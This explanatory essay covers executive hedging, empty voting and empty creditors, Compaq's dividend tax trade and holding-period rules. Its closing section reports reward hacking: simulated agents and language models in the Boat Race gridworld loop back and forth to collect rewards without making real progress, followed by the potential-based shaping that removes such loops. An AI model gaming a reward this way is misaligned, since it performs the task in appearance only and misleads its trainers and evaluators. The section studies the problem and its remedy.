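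It is also hard to say how common hedging was. The 2009 study's total averages only about 183 reported hedges a year across all American public companies. Dye and Sridhar cite a press count of 107 companies whose executives reported hedges in 2009, up from 48 in 2007, and a report that over a quarter of the partners at Goldman Sachs hedged between 2007 and 2010. But Colonnello and colleagues cite a study of 98 large American financial firms that found no such hedges by chief executives at the start of the financial crisis. Both findings could easily be right, because most banks banned these deals for their top executives but not for everyone below them.

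### Selling old shares when new ones arrive

An executive who can't sell or hedge her new shares may still own older ones that she can sell. If the company grants her 10,000 restricted shares, which she can't sell yet, she can sell 10,000 unrestricted ones without a bank's help and return her exposure to what it was before the grant.

Colonnello and colleagues estimated how many shares top executives at American public companies sold in response to each kind of share-based pay from 1992 to 2020. Executives largely offset grants of restricted shares and the shares they received by exercising options (rights to buy shares at a set price). They mostly accepted the extra exposure from new option grants.

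In the eighth year on the job, sales reduced the average chief executive's ownership by about 11%, counting options as shares. The reduction was worth $14.4 million, or 10.4 times annual salary and cash bonus. On a rougher calculation, the average chief executive had by then shed ownership worth up to $53.4 million since taking the job.

Selling shares is a milder practice than Weil's swap. Chief executives' average ownership still rose, from 0.33% of the company's shares at appointment to 1.22% ten years later. The sales cancelled much of the new incentive but not the existing one. They are also easier to see than hedges, since insiders report them in the more widely read part of the form. Colonnello and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations, and some executives would have sold shares anyway.

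The executives' motives are also unclear. If they sold to spread their risk, those with the most wealth tied up in the company should have been the most likely to sell, but there is little sign of this in the data. Tax may be a stronger motive in some cases.

### Stated and effective incentives

Hedging makes the published figures for executive pay misleading. Suppose a chief executive receives a fixed salary plus a fraction B of some measure of the company's performance. She then gives a bank a fraction β of that measure in exchange for a fixed payment. Her exposure is now

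b = B − β.

Dye and Sridhar call B, which appears in the company's filings, the stated pay-for-performance sensitivity. They distinguish it from the effective sensitivity, b, which takes into account the executive's dealings with the bank. In their model, she chooses how hard to work after she has hedged, so her effort depends on b.

A company that expects this can raise B. If the board wants her to bear 2% of changes in the company's value and expects her to pass on a third of the stake it gives her, it has to give her 3%. A journalist or researcher who measured her incentive by the 3% would overstate it by half.

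The board cannot simply add back the stake the executive hedges away, because in the model she buys more hedging as B rises. Dye and Sridhar show that the stated figure is at or above the level the company would choose if banks offered no hedges, while the effective figure is at or below it. Colonnello and colleagues ask whether shareholders already do something similar by granting more shares than executives will keep, but do not answer the question.

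In Dye and Sridhar's model, whether a company should let an executive hedge her stock pay depends on the bank's price. If the bank charges only what the hedge is worth, the company does equally well whether it buys the hedge or lets her buy it. If the bank charges more, the company does better to forbid her to hedge and deal with the bank itself, because it then controls how much risk she keeps. At a high enough price, nobody should hedge. The 51-cent margin in the collar example suggests that real prices exceed what the hedges are worth, which favours a ban. But the executive may know better than the board which hedge would work, and in some such cases in the model, the company does better to let her choose.

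### When a hedge makes incentives cheaper

A company's share price depends partly on its executives and partly on things they can't control, such as interest rates or a fall in the whole market. A cautious executive wants extra pay for bearing the risk they can't control, and the company gets no extra effort in return.

Suppose the executive with $10 million of shares bets $10 million against a stock-market index. If the market falls by 20% and her shares fall by 15%, she loses $1.5 million on the shares, gains $2 million on the index and finishes $500,000 ahead. If her shares fall by 25%, she finishes $500,000 behind. Her gain or loss still depends on how her shares perform relative to the market. Under the collar, she would have lost $1 million in both cases. The legal scholar David Schizer argued that a hedge against the market could even strengthen an executive's motivation, because it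 turns her holding into a bet that her shares will beat the market.

In *Implications of Executive Hedge Markets for Firm Value Maximization* (2006), Çelen and Özertürk worked out a similar argument for risks specific to one company. In their model, the company's value is

γe + δ + ε,

where e is the manager's effort, γ is how much effort adds, δ is a constant and ε is luck, with variance σ². Effort costs the manager e²/2. She can buy a security whose payoff is correlated with ε but does not depend on her effort. Write z for the square of that correlation and r for her dislike of risk. If she owns a fraction b of the company, she chooses e = γb however much of the security she holds. Shareholders then do best by setting

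b = γ² / (γ² + rσ²(1 − z)).

With γ and rσ² both equal to 1 and no security useful for hedging, the best stake is one half. If a security removes half the variance, the best stake rises to two thirds, and the manager's effort rises in the same proportion. These stakes are far too large for a public company, but the direction of the change matters more than the size. When the manager can hedge against luck, shareholders can give her a larger stake in the part of the outcome she controls.

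The result is different if she hedges with swaps on the company's own value. A bank that knows it is her only counterparty can predict how hard she will work with the stake she has left, and pay her accordingly. Swaps then do no harm to effort in the model, because the price reflects the effort she no longer makes. But if she can later deal with another bank, each new swap reduces her effort further and hurts the banks that have already paid. The banks anticipate this and offer less from the start. She then makes no swaps unless she dislikes the risk enough, in which case she swaps away her whole stake and makes no effort. A good enough security of the other kind prevents this collapse, because she no longer wants the swaps.

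Another argument for allowing hedges is that an executive who can't hedge may protect her savings by making the company safer, for example by turning down a risky but profitable project. Çelen and Özertürk find that a well-matched hedge reduces this temptation, and the SEC also describes this as a possible benefit of hedging.

The case is sound in theory, but there is little evidence that executives have hedged in the way it recommends. Collars, forwards and swaps on a company's own shares remove the effects of good and bad management along with those of luck. The 2009 study found no more hedging at companies with volatile shares, where executives have most to gain from shedding risk. The 2015 version found no change in investment or company risk, which might have appeared if hedging had made executives bolder. A company can get much of the benefit by paying managers for performance relative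 to their industry, without letting them hedge through banks.

### Disclosure rules and bans

American law lets companies decide whether executives may hedge their stock, but requires them to disclose the decision. Section 955 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform, ordered the SEC to write the disclosure rule. The Senate committee behind the section wanted shareholders to know whether executives could escape requirements to hold stock and get paid even if the company did badly. The SEC finished the rule, Item 407(i) of Regulation S-K, in 2018. Most companies had to comply when electing directors in financial years starting on or after 1 July 2019, and smaller or newer companies a year later.

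Under the SEC's Item 407(i), a company must describe any practice or policy on hedging by its employees and directors, including who it covers and which transactions it allows or forbids. If it has none, it must disclose that or state that it generally permits hedging. Item 407(i) does not require anyone to bear risk, unlike the holding-period rules in tax law, which make an investor bear it for a minimum time. The SEC chose not to define "hedge" so that companies would not overlook new products that fell outside a fixed list.

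Officers and directors already had to report derivative hedges within two business days, but investors could not always tell why the reports showed no hedge. The company might have banned hedging, its executives might not have wanted to hedge, or someone might have failed to report a hedge. The policy helps investors distinguish the first two possibilities, but it does not help them detect an unreported hedge.

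The SEC checked the 2017 proxy statements of 100 companies in each of four groups. The table shows how many disclosed a hedging policy for each kind of person.

| Companies | Top executives | Directors | Other employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 97 | 77 | 51 |
| S&P SmallCap 600 | 71 | 60 | 33 |
| Emerging growth companies | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Smaller reporting companies | 7 | 6 | 1 |

All or nearly all of these policies banned or restricted hedging. In 2012, only 67% of S&P 500 companies and 29% of a sample from the SmallCap 600 had disclosed one for top executives. The increase came before anyone had to comply with Item 407(i), so the rule can't have caused it directly. The SEC suggests that companies may have been preparing for the rule and that shareholders were also demanding such policies. Haynes Boone's *New SEC Rules Regarding Disclosure of Hedging Policies Are Now Effective*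 explains that ISS, which advises large investors on how to vote, treats hedging by insiders as a governance failure that could lead it to oppose a director. Directors' fear of losing their seats may well have led more companies to adopt these policies than the disclosure rule did.

Colonnello and colleagues read the new disclosures for the 2019 financial year from a small random sample of companies and found that the companies overwhelmingly prohibited hedging by executives. They conclude that top executives are unlikely to use derivative hedges extensively now, though many cases probably go unreported. A company can enforce its ban only if it learns of an executive's private contract with a bank.

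On 13 November 2026, the SEC proposed to cut the number of executives whose pay a company must report in detail to two, from typically five or more (SEC, 2026). It also proposed to delete a list of 15 example topics for the accompanying discussion, one of which is hedging policy. Companies would still have a separate duty to disclose their hedging policies under Item 407, which the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would not amend. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing rules still apply to proxy statements for 2027. If the SEC adopts the changes in 2027, most companies would first have to follow them in 2029.

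Another SEC proposal could affect how shareholders use hedging disclosures, which some investors consult when they vote on shareholder proposals to ban hedging. In September 2026, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* proposed leaving such shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own documents. It would also amend Item 407.

Governments have banned hedging outright in some cases. During the financial crisis, the United States required financial institutions that received aid to forbid their executives to hedge their pay. The European Union has a lasting ban for banks under its Capital Requirements Directive, which requires senior staff and others who take significant risks to promise not to use personal hedging or insurance on their pay to undermine the link between pay and risk. A bank can't see everything in its employees' private accounts,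 so the ban relies heavily on that promise.

In a clawback, a company takes back pay that it awarded on the basis of incorrect accounts. An executive insured against clawbacks would keep the value of the bonus even after the results behind it turned out to be wrong. Rule 10D-1, which the US SEC adopted in 2022, bars listed companies from compensating executives for clawed-back pay or covering the premiums on their insurance. Executives may still buy a policy with their own money, so the rule makes this hedge more expensive but does not forbid it.

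## Keeping votes, claims and tax credits without the risk

The bonus here is a right that comes with ownership, and an owner can sometimes keep that right while passing the risk to someone else. For example, an executive who hedges her shares with a collar still votes all of them. Company law gives shareholders votes partly because they lose money when the company does badly, which gives them a reason to vote carefully. Lenders have powers over a borrower in trouble for much the same reason, and Congress meant certain tax benefits for people who really own the shares that bring them.

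### Perry's votes in Mylan

In *Empty Voting and Hidden (Morphable) Ownership* (2006), Henry Hu and Bernard Black, then law professors at the University of Texas, define "empty voting" as holding more voting power than economic ownership, which can be small, zero or negative. For example, a fund that owns 100 shares and has bet against 150 has 100 votes but makes money when the share price falls.

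One of their examples is Perry Corp., an American hedge fund that owned seven million shares in King Pharmaceuticals in 2004, according to McGraw Hill's *Empty voting*. On 26 July that year, Mylan Laboratories, a generic drug maker, agreed to buy King with Mylan shares. The deal offered King's shareholders a 61% premium, according to Hunton's *Corporate Law Update*. Mylan's share price fell sharply. The shareholders of both companies still had to approve the deal.

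Perry then sold Mylan shares short to match its King shares, as *Merger Arbitrage, Beneficial Ownership Reporting and Proxy Contests* (2009) recounts. In a short sale, a trader borrows shares, sells them and must return them later. If the merger went through, Perry's King shares would turn into Mylan shares, which it could return to the lender. It would keep the difference between what the two holdings were worth when it made the trade, whatever happened to Mylan's price afterwards. If the merger failed, King's price would probably drop and Perry would lose money. Traders call this kind of bet on a deal closing merger arbitrage.

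Suppose a completed merger was worth $5 more per King share to Perry than a failed one. On seven million shares, that is $35 million, so each percentage point added to the chance of approval was worth $350,000.

On 7 September, a group led by the activist investor Carl Icahn, who opposed the deal, reported its stake in Mylan. Perry bought 26.6 million Mylan shares, or 9.9% of the company, so that it could vote for the merger. The SEC found that Perry also entered into swaps designed to remove any financial exposure to the shares. The swaps worked much like the one Autotote's chief executive had used ten years earlier.

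Other Mylan shareholders had to ask whether King was worth the price, while Perry did better the more Mylan paid. The swaps alone would have left Perry indifferent to Mylan's future, but its King shares gave it a reason to vote for a deal that was bad for Mylan. An empty voter with no other interest might vote carelessly, but would have little reason to vote against the company's interests.

Mylan dropped the purchase, so Perry gained nothing from the votes. By March 2005 Perry was planning to sell its whole stake, as FDAnews' *Mylan's Biggest Holder Set to Unload Shares* (2005) reported.

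The SEC's case against Perry concerned late disclosure. According to Haas (2009), *SEC Resolves Empty Voting Action Involving King-Mylan Merger*, the SEC's position was that Perry should have reported its stake within ten days of reaching 5%, because it had bought the shares to influence a vote. Perry had instead relied on a form that some investors can file up to 45 days after the end of the year. It settled for $150,000 in July 2009, according to Davis Polk's *SEC Charges Perry Capital with Disclosure Violations*. Perry managed about $8.8 billion at the time. It had earlier told Compliance Week that it had acted properly and on legal advice.

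A fund that filed the right form on time could apparently have done the same thing without a penalty. Prompt disclosure helps because other shareholders can organise against a large block of votes if they know about it, but they still have to outvote the fund, and they may fail. The SEC asked for public comment on empty voting in 2010.

### Lenders who are insured against default

Lenders can shed their risk with a credit default swap, in which a seller collects a regular premium and covers the lender's loss if the borrower defaults. The insured lender keeps its powers as a creditor, including the power to refuse when a struggling borrower asks to pay less. Economists call such a lender an empty creditor. If its cover exceeds the most it could lose, it will gain from a default.

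Bolton and Oehmke (2011), in *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem*, argue that this insurance has a benefit as well as a drawback. In their model, the borrower can't commit to paying, so it may default even when it has the money, hoping to negotiate a reduction. Economists call this strategic default. An insured lender loses less if the borrower goes bankrupt, so it can hold out for more.

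A simplified example shows both effects. A company owes $90 million, and its lender would recover $40 million if it went bankrupt. The company is equally likely to be able to pay the full $90 million or only $60 million. It offers the least the lender will accept, which is what the lender would get from a bankruptcy. The insurance premium equals the average payout.

| Insurance payout in bankruptcy | If the company can pay 90 | If it can pay only 60 | Lender's average after premium | Company's average | Total |
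|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pays 40 | Pays 40 | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| 20 | Pays 60 | Pays 60 | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| 50 | Pays 90 | Goes bankrupt | 65 | 0 | 65 |

Without insurance, even a company that could repay everything pays only $40 million, so nobody would lend it more than that. With $20 million of insurance, the lender can refuse any repayment below $60 million. A project that costs $55 million can then get a loan, and the company never goes bankrupt.

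The lender does even better with $50 million of cover. If the company has the money, it pays the lender $90 million. If the company has only $60 million, the lender prefers bankruptcy, where it recovers $40 million and collects $50 million from the swap seller. After a $25 million premium, the lender averages $65 million, which is $5 million more than with the smaller policy. But the company loses $15 million on average, so together they are $10 million worse off. In their full model, Bolton and Oehmke also find that lenders buy too much insurance and cause too many costly bankruptcies.

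The seller of the swap would like to prevent this. In the last row of the table, the seller could give the company $30 million towards the debt instead of paying the lender $50 million after a bankruptcy. Danis and Gamba find that investors in credit default swaps could solve at least part of the problem by intervening.

The evidence that insurance causes bankruptcies is mixed. *Distressed Debt Restructuring in the Presence of Credit Default Swaps* examined American companies outside finance that restructured their debts between January 2007 and June 2011. It found no sign that access to insurance made companies more likely to go bankrupt instead of reaching an agreement with creditors. When companies did reach an agreement, prices after the exchange implied that creditors recovered more at companies more likely to have empty creditors, which fits the bargaining half of the model.

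*Identifying Empty Creditors with a Shock and Microdata* did find the harm, using records of banks' loans and swaps and a change in German insolvency law. Once the effect of empty creditors was gone, the estimated probability of default fell at companies with swaps. It fell more where creditors had hedged more and where a few of them held most of the debt. Safer companies and those with long relationships with their lenders were less affected. The default estimates came at least partly from the banks, so they are weaker evidence than a count of bankruptcies.

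Insured and uninsured companies are hard to compare because lenders choose which companies' defaults to insure against. Colonnello, Efing and Zucchi (2016), in *Shareholder Bargaining Power and the Emergence of Empty Creditors*, found more insurance on companies with powerful shareholders, who would be tough negotiators. Such companies may also differ in other ways. Insurance probably helps lenders bargain, but its effect on the number of bankruptcies is uncertain.

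### Compaq's purchase of Royal Dutch shares

American tax law requires taxpayers to bear risk for a minimum time to get some benefits. Neither company law nor debt law required this of Perry or an insured lender. A trade by the computer maker Compaq shows the purpose of the tax requirement.

When a foreign country taxes a dividend, an American shareholder can usually subtract that tax from their American tax bill. This foreign tax credit keeps two countries from both taxing the same income. Compaq obtained this credit by owning shares for a few minutes at a time.

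In July 1992, Compaq made a capital gain of $231.7 million on shares in another company. An investment firm called Twenty-First Securities heard about the gain and wrote to Compaq, offering ways to take advantage of it. They met for about an hour on 15 September, and Compaq agreed to one of the proposals the next day.

That afternoon, Twenty-First bought for Compaq ten million certificates representing shares in Royal Dutch Petroleum. The seller was another of Twenty-First's clients, and the firm immediately sold the certificates back to that client. It did this in 23 pairs of trades on the New York Stock Exchange, all within about an hour.

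The purchases settled the next day and the sales settled four days later, so Compaq was the registered owner on the date that determined who got the dividend, although it had already agreed to sell. According to the U.S. Tax Court's *Compaq Computer Corp. v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* (1999), Twenty-First set the prices so that Compaq paid the market price plus the dividend after Dutch tax.

| | $ million |
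|---|---|
| Bought for 887.58, sold for 868.41 | −19.17 |
| Dividend | +22.55 |
| Dutch tax on the dividend | −3.38 |
| Fees and interest | −1.49 |
| **Cash result before American tax** | **−1.49** |
| American credit for the Dutch tax | +3.38 |
| American tax on the reported profit | −0.64 |
| **Result after all taxes** | **+1.25** |

The side payment in the formula for total gain was the $3.38 million credit, which cost $2.13 million in fees and tax to get. Compaq used most of the credit against tax on its other income. It also needed the earlier capital gain, because a company can deduct capital losses only from capital gains. Without a gain, it would have owed tax on the whole $22.55 million dividend and could not have deducted the loss on the shares that year.

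The Tax Court rejected the arrangement in 1999. Courts can ignore a transaction that has no economic substance, which broadly means no reasonable chance of profit and no purpose besides saving tax. The court counted the Dutch tax as a cost but left out the American credit, and found a loss of $1,486,755. It noted that Compaq's assistant treasurer had done no cash-flow analysis and had shredded Twenty-First's spreadsheet a year later. The court denied Compaq the credit and the deduction for its capital loss, and imposed a penalty for negligence.

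The Fifth Circuit's *Compaq Computer Corporation and Subsidiaries versus Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2001) reversed all of this on appeal. The court's main point was that tax someone else pays on your behalf is still your income, as when an employer withholds tax from wages. Compaq's dividend was therefore the full $22.55 million, so the company made a profit of $1.89 million before tax and $1.25 million after. The judges thought the Tax Court should have counted both the Dutch tax and the American credit, or neither. Another appeals court had approved an identical trade by a different company earlier that year.

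The Fifth Circuit also found that the trades carried real risk. Other traders on the floor could have taken part of any order, Royal Dutch might have paid a different dividend, and the market price changed between the sixth and seventh trades. Twenty-First responded by adjusting its later prices. The judges added that a taxpayer may eliminate risk where it legitimately can. FERC, by contrast, disregarded small leftover risks in the electricity traders' case, though that case concerned market manipulation.

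The appeals court was right that counting only one of the two taxes is inconsistent, but leaving both out hides where the profit came from. Compaq paid the seller for the dividend net of Dutch tax but reported the dividend before tax. Its "pre-tax profit" was therefore money that had gone to the Dutch government, and the trade made sense only because the United States gave that money back.

### A holding period that stops during a hedge

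In 1997, before either court ruled, Congress changed the law for later trades. Section 901(k) of the tax code, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code § 901*, denies the credit for foreign tax withheld from a dividend to anyone who holds the shares for 15 days or less around the dividend. It counts the days the same way as section 246(c), an older rule on the deduction companies get for dividends from other companies.

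Companies can use that deduction in a similar trade. A company buys a share for $100, collects a $2 dividend and sells the share for $98. It has made nothing, but it can deduct the $2 loss from its capital gains and pay tax on only part of the dividend. According to Counsel Stack's *Rules applying to deductions for dividends received*, Congress responded by adding a holding period in 1958 and raising it from 15 days to 45 in 1984.

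Until 1997, days of ownership long before the dividend also counted towards qualifying for the deduction. An investor who had owned shares for months could hedge them just before the dividend and still qualify. Now the only days that count are those within a window around the ex-dividend date, the first day on which a buyer of the share no longer gets the dividend.

| Benefit | Days the holder must count | Window |
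|---|---|---|
| Credit for foreign tax on a dividend | At least 16 | 31 days |
| Deduction for dividends from other companies | At least 46 | 91 days |
| Deduction for certain dividends from foreign companies in which the holder owns 10% or more | At least 366 | 731 days |

The first two periods are longer for certain preference shares, whose dividends can cover more than a year. Under Tax Notes' *Sec. 246 Rules applying to deductions for dividends received*, the holder counts the day of sale but not the day of purchase. She must also leave out any days when she has reduced her risk of loss by certain means, such as an option to sell the shares, a contract to sell them or a short sale.

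Suppose a share goes ex-dividend on 16 May. The window for the foreign tax credit opens 15 days earlier, on 1 May, and closes on 31 May. An investor buys shares on 4 May and sells them on 26 May. On 10 May she buys the right to sell her shares at their current price, and she gets rid of that right on 19 May. An official example for short sales excludes the period from the day after the hedge starts to the day it ends, and her option is treated the same way in the count below.

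| Dates | Her position | Days counted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Buys the shares | 0 |
| 5–10 May | Bears the risk | 6 |
| 11–19 May | Holds the right to sell | 0 |
| 20–26 May | Bears the risk, then sells | 7 |
| **Total** | | **13** |

She has owned the shares for 22 days that could count, but only 13 do, so she loses the foreign tax credit. If she waited until 29 May to sell, she would reach 16 days and keep the credit. If she had used a short sale that was still open on 16 May, more days might not have helped, because a short seller has to pay the share's lender an amount equal to the dividend, and the law separately denies the credit to the extent that the holder owes such payments.

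Compaq would have easily failed section 901(k)'s holding requirement. Even counting by settlement dates, it held the shares for only four days, and it had a contract to sell them throughout. It could still have deducted the Dutch tax from its income, because section 901(k) takes away only the credit. At Compaq's 34% tax rate, having the deduction instead of the credit would have turned its $1.25 million gain into a loss of about $1 million.

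Waiting would also have been unattractive. If Royal Dutch shares had a volatility of 20% a year, the standard deviation of the gain or loss on $888 million of them over 16 days would be about $37 million. Few treasurers would take that risk for $1.25 million. The holding period adds no risk for an investor who meant to own the shares anyway.

### What stops the clock, and what does not

Since 1984 the law has also paused the holding period for hedges in "substantially similar or related property", because investors would otherwise hedge with similar shares. The Code of Federal Regulations' *26 CFR 1.246-5* (2004) includes property whose value mainly reflects the same company, industry or economic factor as the shares, if its price is expected to move roughly in step with theirs or opposite to it. A bet against one gold company pauses the holding period for shares in another when both mainly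 hold gold and their prices have moved together. A bet against one carmaker does not pause it for shares in another, because the companies' managers and debts also affect their share prices.

The regulation also covers guarantees against most of a fall in price, and hedges that a related person or company holds to avoid the rule. City Power's owner searched for pairs of prices that barely diverged, and an investor could do something similar with two baskets of shares. An anti-abuse rule covers such cases if the position is expected to track the investor's holdings almost exactly and a principal purpose of the plan is to save much more tax than it is expected to earn before tax.

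Investors who protect a varied set of shares against a general fall in the market get more lenient treatment. A bet against an index of 20 or more shares counts as a hedge only if the investor's own holdings match at least 70% of it by value. In the regulation's example, an investor with $4,200 of shares bets $6,750 against an index, and her shares match $4,100 of the bet, or 61%. Because that is below the threshold, the rule then tests a smaller part of the bet. At 80% of its size, or $5,400, her shares match $3,780, which is exactly 70%, so $3,780 of her shares count as hedged.

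The IRS's *Chief Counsel Advice 201827011* (2018) deals with a less subtle case. A group of companies bought a fund that tracked a share index, used swaps to bet against the same index, and claimed the deduction for the fund's dividends. The IRS's lawyers concluded that the group could not have the deduction because the time it was hedged by the swaps did not count toward the required holding period.

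Some ways of reducing risk remain open:

- An investor can hedge with loosely related shares, such as those of a rival carmaker, though this leaves her with much of the risk.
- She can sell someone else the right to buy her shares at a set price. The payment she receives cushions a small fall, and the law exempts certain contracts of this kind, known as qualified covered calls.
- She can buy a right to sell a related index at a price far below today's, which protects her only in a crash. This generally does not stop the clock, unless it belongs to a strategy that offsets most changes in the value of her shares. A right to sell the same shares stops it at any price.
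- She can hedge outside the window, or for up to 15 of its 31 days if she holds the shares throughout.

Section 901(k) also exempts some securities dealers for shares they hold in the course of an active business abroad, if the foreign country taxes their profits and meets certain other conditions. Like bookmakers, these dealers hedge as part of their ordinary work.

The last gap in the list exists because the law sets a minimum number of days. The law makes investors bear enough risk around the dividend that the credit is a poor reason to buy the shares, but it doesn't require them to bear risk on the day of the dividend or for most of the year. A longer period would deter more trades made for the credit, but it would also deny the credit to more investors who sell early for ordinary reasons.

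The rule costs those investors money. Suppose an American company buys foreign shares as a genuine investment, receives a $10,000 dividend less $1,500 in foreign tax, and has to sell after ten days because it needs the cash. It loses the $1,500 credit and gets a deduction worth $315 at a 21% tax rate, so the rule costs it $1,185 even though it never hedged. The rule also applies regardless of motive, so an investor who hedges because she is worried about a fall in the share price can lose the credit too.

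Honest investors also have to work out which hedges are safe. Some asked for a simple exemption for any hedge whose price had a low enough correlation with the shares. The tax authorities refused in the IRS's *Dividends Received Deduction Holding Period Reduced* (1995) because they could not find a workable threshold for all cases. They did withdraw a proposed example that treated certain preference shares as similar to government bonds, after critics pointed out that the company's credit risk also affects the shares' price. Whether such a hedge stops the holding period from running still depends on the facts of each case, so a cautious investor may leave her shares unhedged even when the law would allow the hedge.

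## Doing and undoing the rewarded step

Some reward schemes let an agent reverse a rewarded step and repeat it immediately, any number of times. Compaq would have had to wait for another dividend to repeat its trade. This agent cancels its first action with its second, whereas the electricity traders held two opposite positions at the same time.

If an agent receives a reward of s each time it does a step, and doing and undoing the step reduces its total reward by k, then n rounds earn it n(s − k) and leave the outcome unchanged. While the agent repeats this cycle, its earnings don't depend on the outcome, so its exposure is effectively zero.

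### A bicycle that rode in circles

The classic case in reinforcement learning is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, which Klassen quotes in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

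The bicycle, riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, gets about 60 metres closer to a distant goal and then 60 metres further away. The program collected the reward on the half of the circle where it approached the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

The same fault appeared 25 years later in a much more capable system. In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to find where in an unfamiliar building a photograph was taken. At each step the agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop. It earned points for stopping near the goal and for every reduction in its distance from it, and lost a little for each step. Other researchers had added a reward for turning to face the goal, but only within a set distance of it.

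The agent learned to enter this area, turn towards the goal, leave, turn back and enter again. It never chose to stop, because turning away outside the area carried no penalty and it could earn the turning reward again on its next visit. The distance reward did not have this weakness, because an agent that moved a metre closer and then a metre back lost the reward it had gained.

Yadav and colleagues guess that earlier researchers missed the loop because it appears only when training is large enough.

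### Language models in the boat race

Researchers recently tested language models on a simple version of the same problem. Boat Race, one of the small test environments published in 2017 as the AI Safety Gridworlds, is a square track of eight cells, four of which contain arrows pointing clockwise. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent gains 3 points for entering an arrow cell clockwise and loses 1 point for every step.

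A full lap takes eight steps and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping onto an arrow and back again takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so eight steps of this also earn 4 points. The designer wants the agent to do laps, but it earns just as much by going back and forth.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave models 50 steps on the track. They recorded the reward and a hidden score that reflects real progress round it.

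| Model | Reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion parameters, after training on the reward | about 22 | near 0 |

The models in the first four rows were not trained on this task. In one run, GPT-5-mini began looping between two cells after step 36, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. This is weak evidence of reward hacking, because the prompt did not include the goal or the rewards. The model may have looped only because it had too little information to decide what to do.

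The last row is stronger evidence. The Qwen2.5 models had negative rewards and negative hidden scores before training, and training on the reward taught them to step back and forth over a single arrow. The smaller versions that Çağatan and Zhao trained, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to do the same. The 14-billion-parameter run on this task stopped before training had fully settled because of its cost. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

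Several remedies failed. Larger models found the same loop, and so did models trained with an entropy bonus, a common way to reward a model for keeping its choices varied. A bonus ten times as large made their output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao tried other remedies only on other gridworlds. Giving credit to individual steps during training did not improve the models' behaviour on those tasks. Neither a longer record of past moves nor prompts that encouraged exploration helped on the one task where they tried them. Telling an untrained model to complete laps did help, as the table shows, but it got less than half the hidden score that Qwen3-235B-Thinking got without that instruction.

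The reward alone seems enough to explain the result on this task. Fifty steps of laps and fifty steps of going back and forth both earn 25 points under the published rules, which fits the scores of about 24 and 22. Çağatan and Zhao instead blame a lack of exploration, saying that the models find a nearby reward and never discover laps. But a model that discovered laps would have gained almost nothing by switching to them, so better exploration would probably not have fixed the boat race.

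### A bonus the agent has to give back

The obvious repair is to charge the agent for undoing the step. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how much to charge. The designer gives every state, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number Φ called its potential. States nearer the goal might have higher potentials. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

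F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it waits. With γ = 1, the agent gains the difference in potential when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back.

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its total shaping reward, discounted to the start, is

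[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) from the second. The same happens to every state in the middle, so after N steps the total is only

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

With γ = 1, an agent that returns to its starting state has earned Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0, whatever it did on the way.

An example in Klassen's lecture has four positions in a row, leading to a goal worth 100 points. The agent loses 1 point for every step before the goal, and there is no discounting. To help the agent learn faster, a designer might add 3 points for each step forward, or give the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The table compares the two bonuses on a four-step loop, leaving out the step penalties. The last column repeats the calculation with γ = 0.9, discounted to the start.

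| Step | 3 points for each step forward | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | +3 | +3 | +2.70 |
| 2 to 3 | +3 | +3 | +2.16 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | −3 | −2.67 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −3 | −2.19 |
| **Total** | **+6** | **0** | **0** |

With the simple bonus, each loop earns 2 points after subtracting the costs of its four steps. An agent that goes straight to the goal earns 106 points, but one that loops ten times first earns 126, so with no time limit the agent does best by never finishing. With the potential-based bonus, each loop loses 4 points.

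When the starting potential isn't zero, discounting changes what an agent earns by standing still. If the potential is −10 and γ is 0.9, standing still earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point at every step. Over an endless run, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded, so the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), or 10 points. The agent would get the same total on any other path, so it has no reason to stand still.

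This is also why the best policy stays the best. Let V(s) be the most an agent can expect to earn from state s under the original reward R, and Q(s, a) the most it can expect if it first takes action a. Suppose shaping changes the value of every state to V(s) − Φ(s). The value of an action is then

E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))] = E[R + γV(s′)] − Φ(s) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where E is the average over the states that might follow. The best action gives V(s) − Φ(s), which confirms the supposition. Because shaping takes the same Φ(s) off every action in a state, it leaves their ranking unchanged. Klassen adds that the same subtraction applies to any policy, so a policy that was nearly the best remains so.

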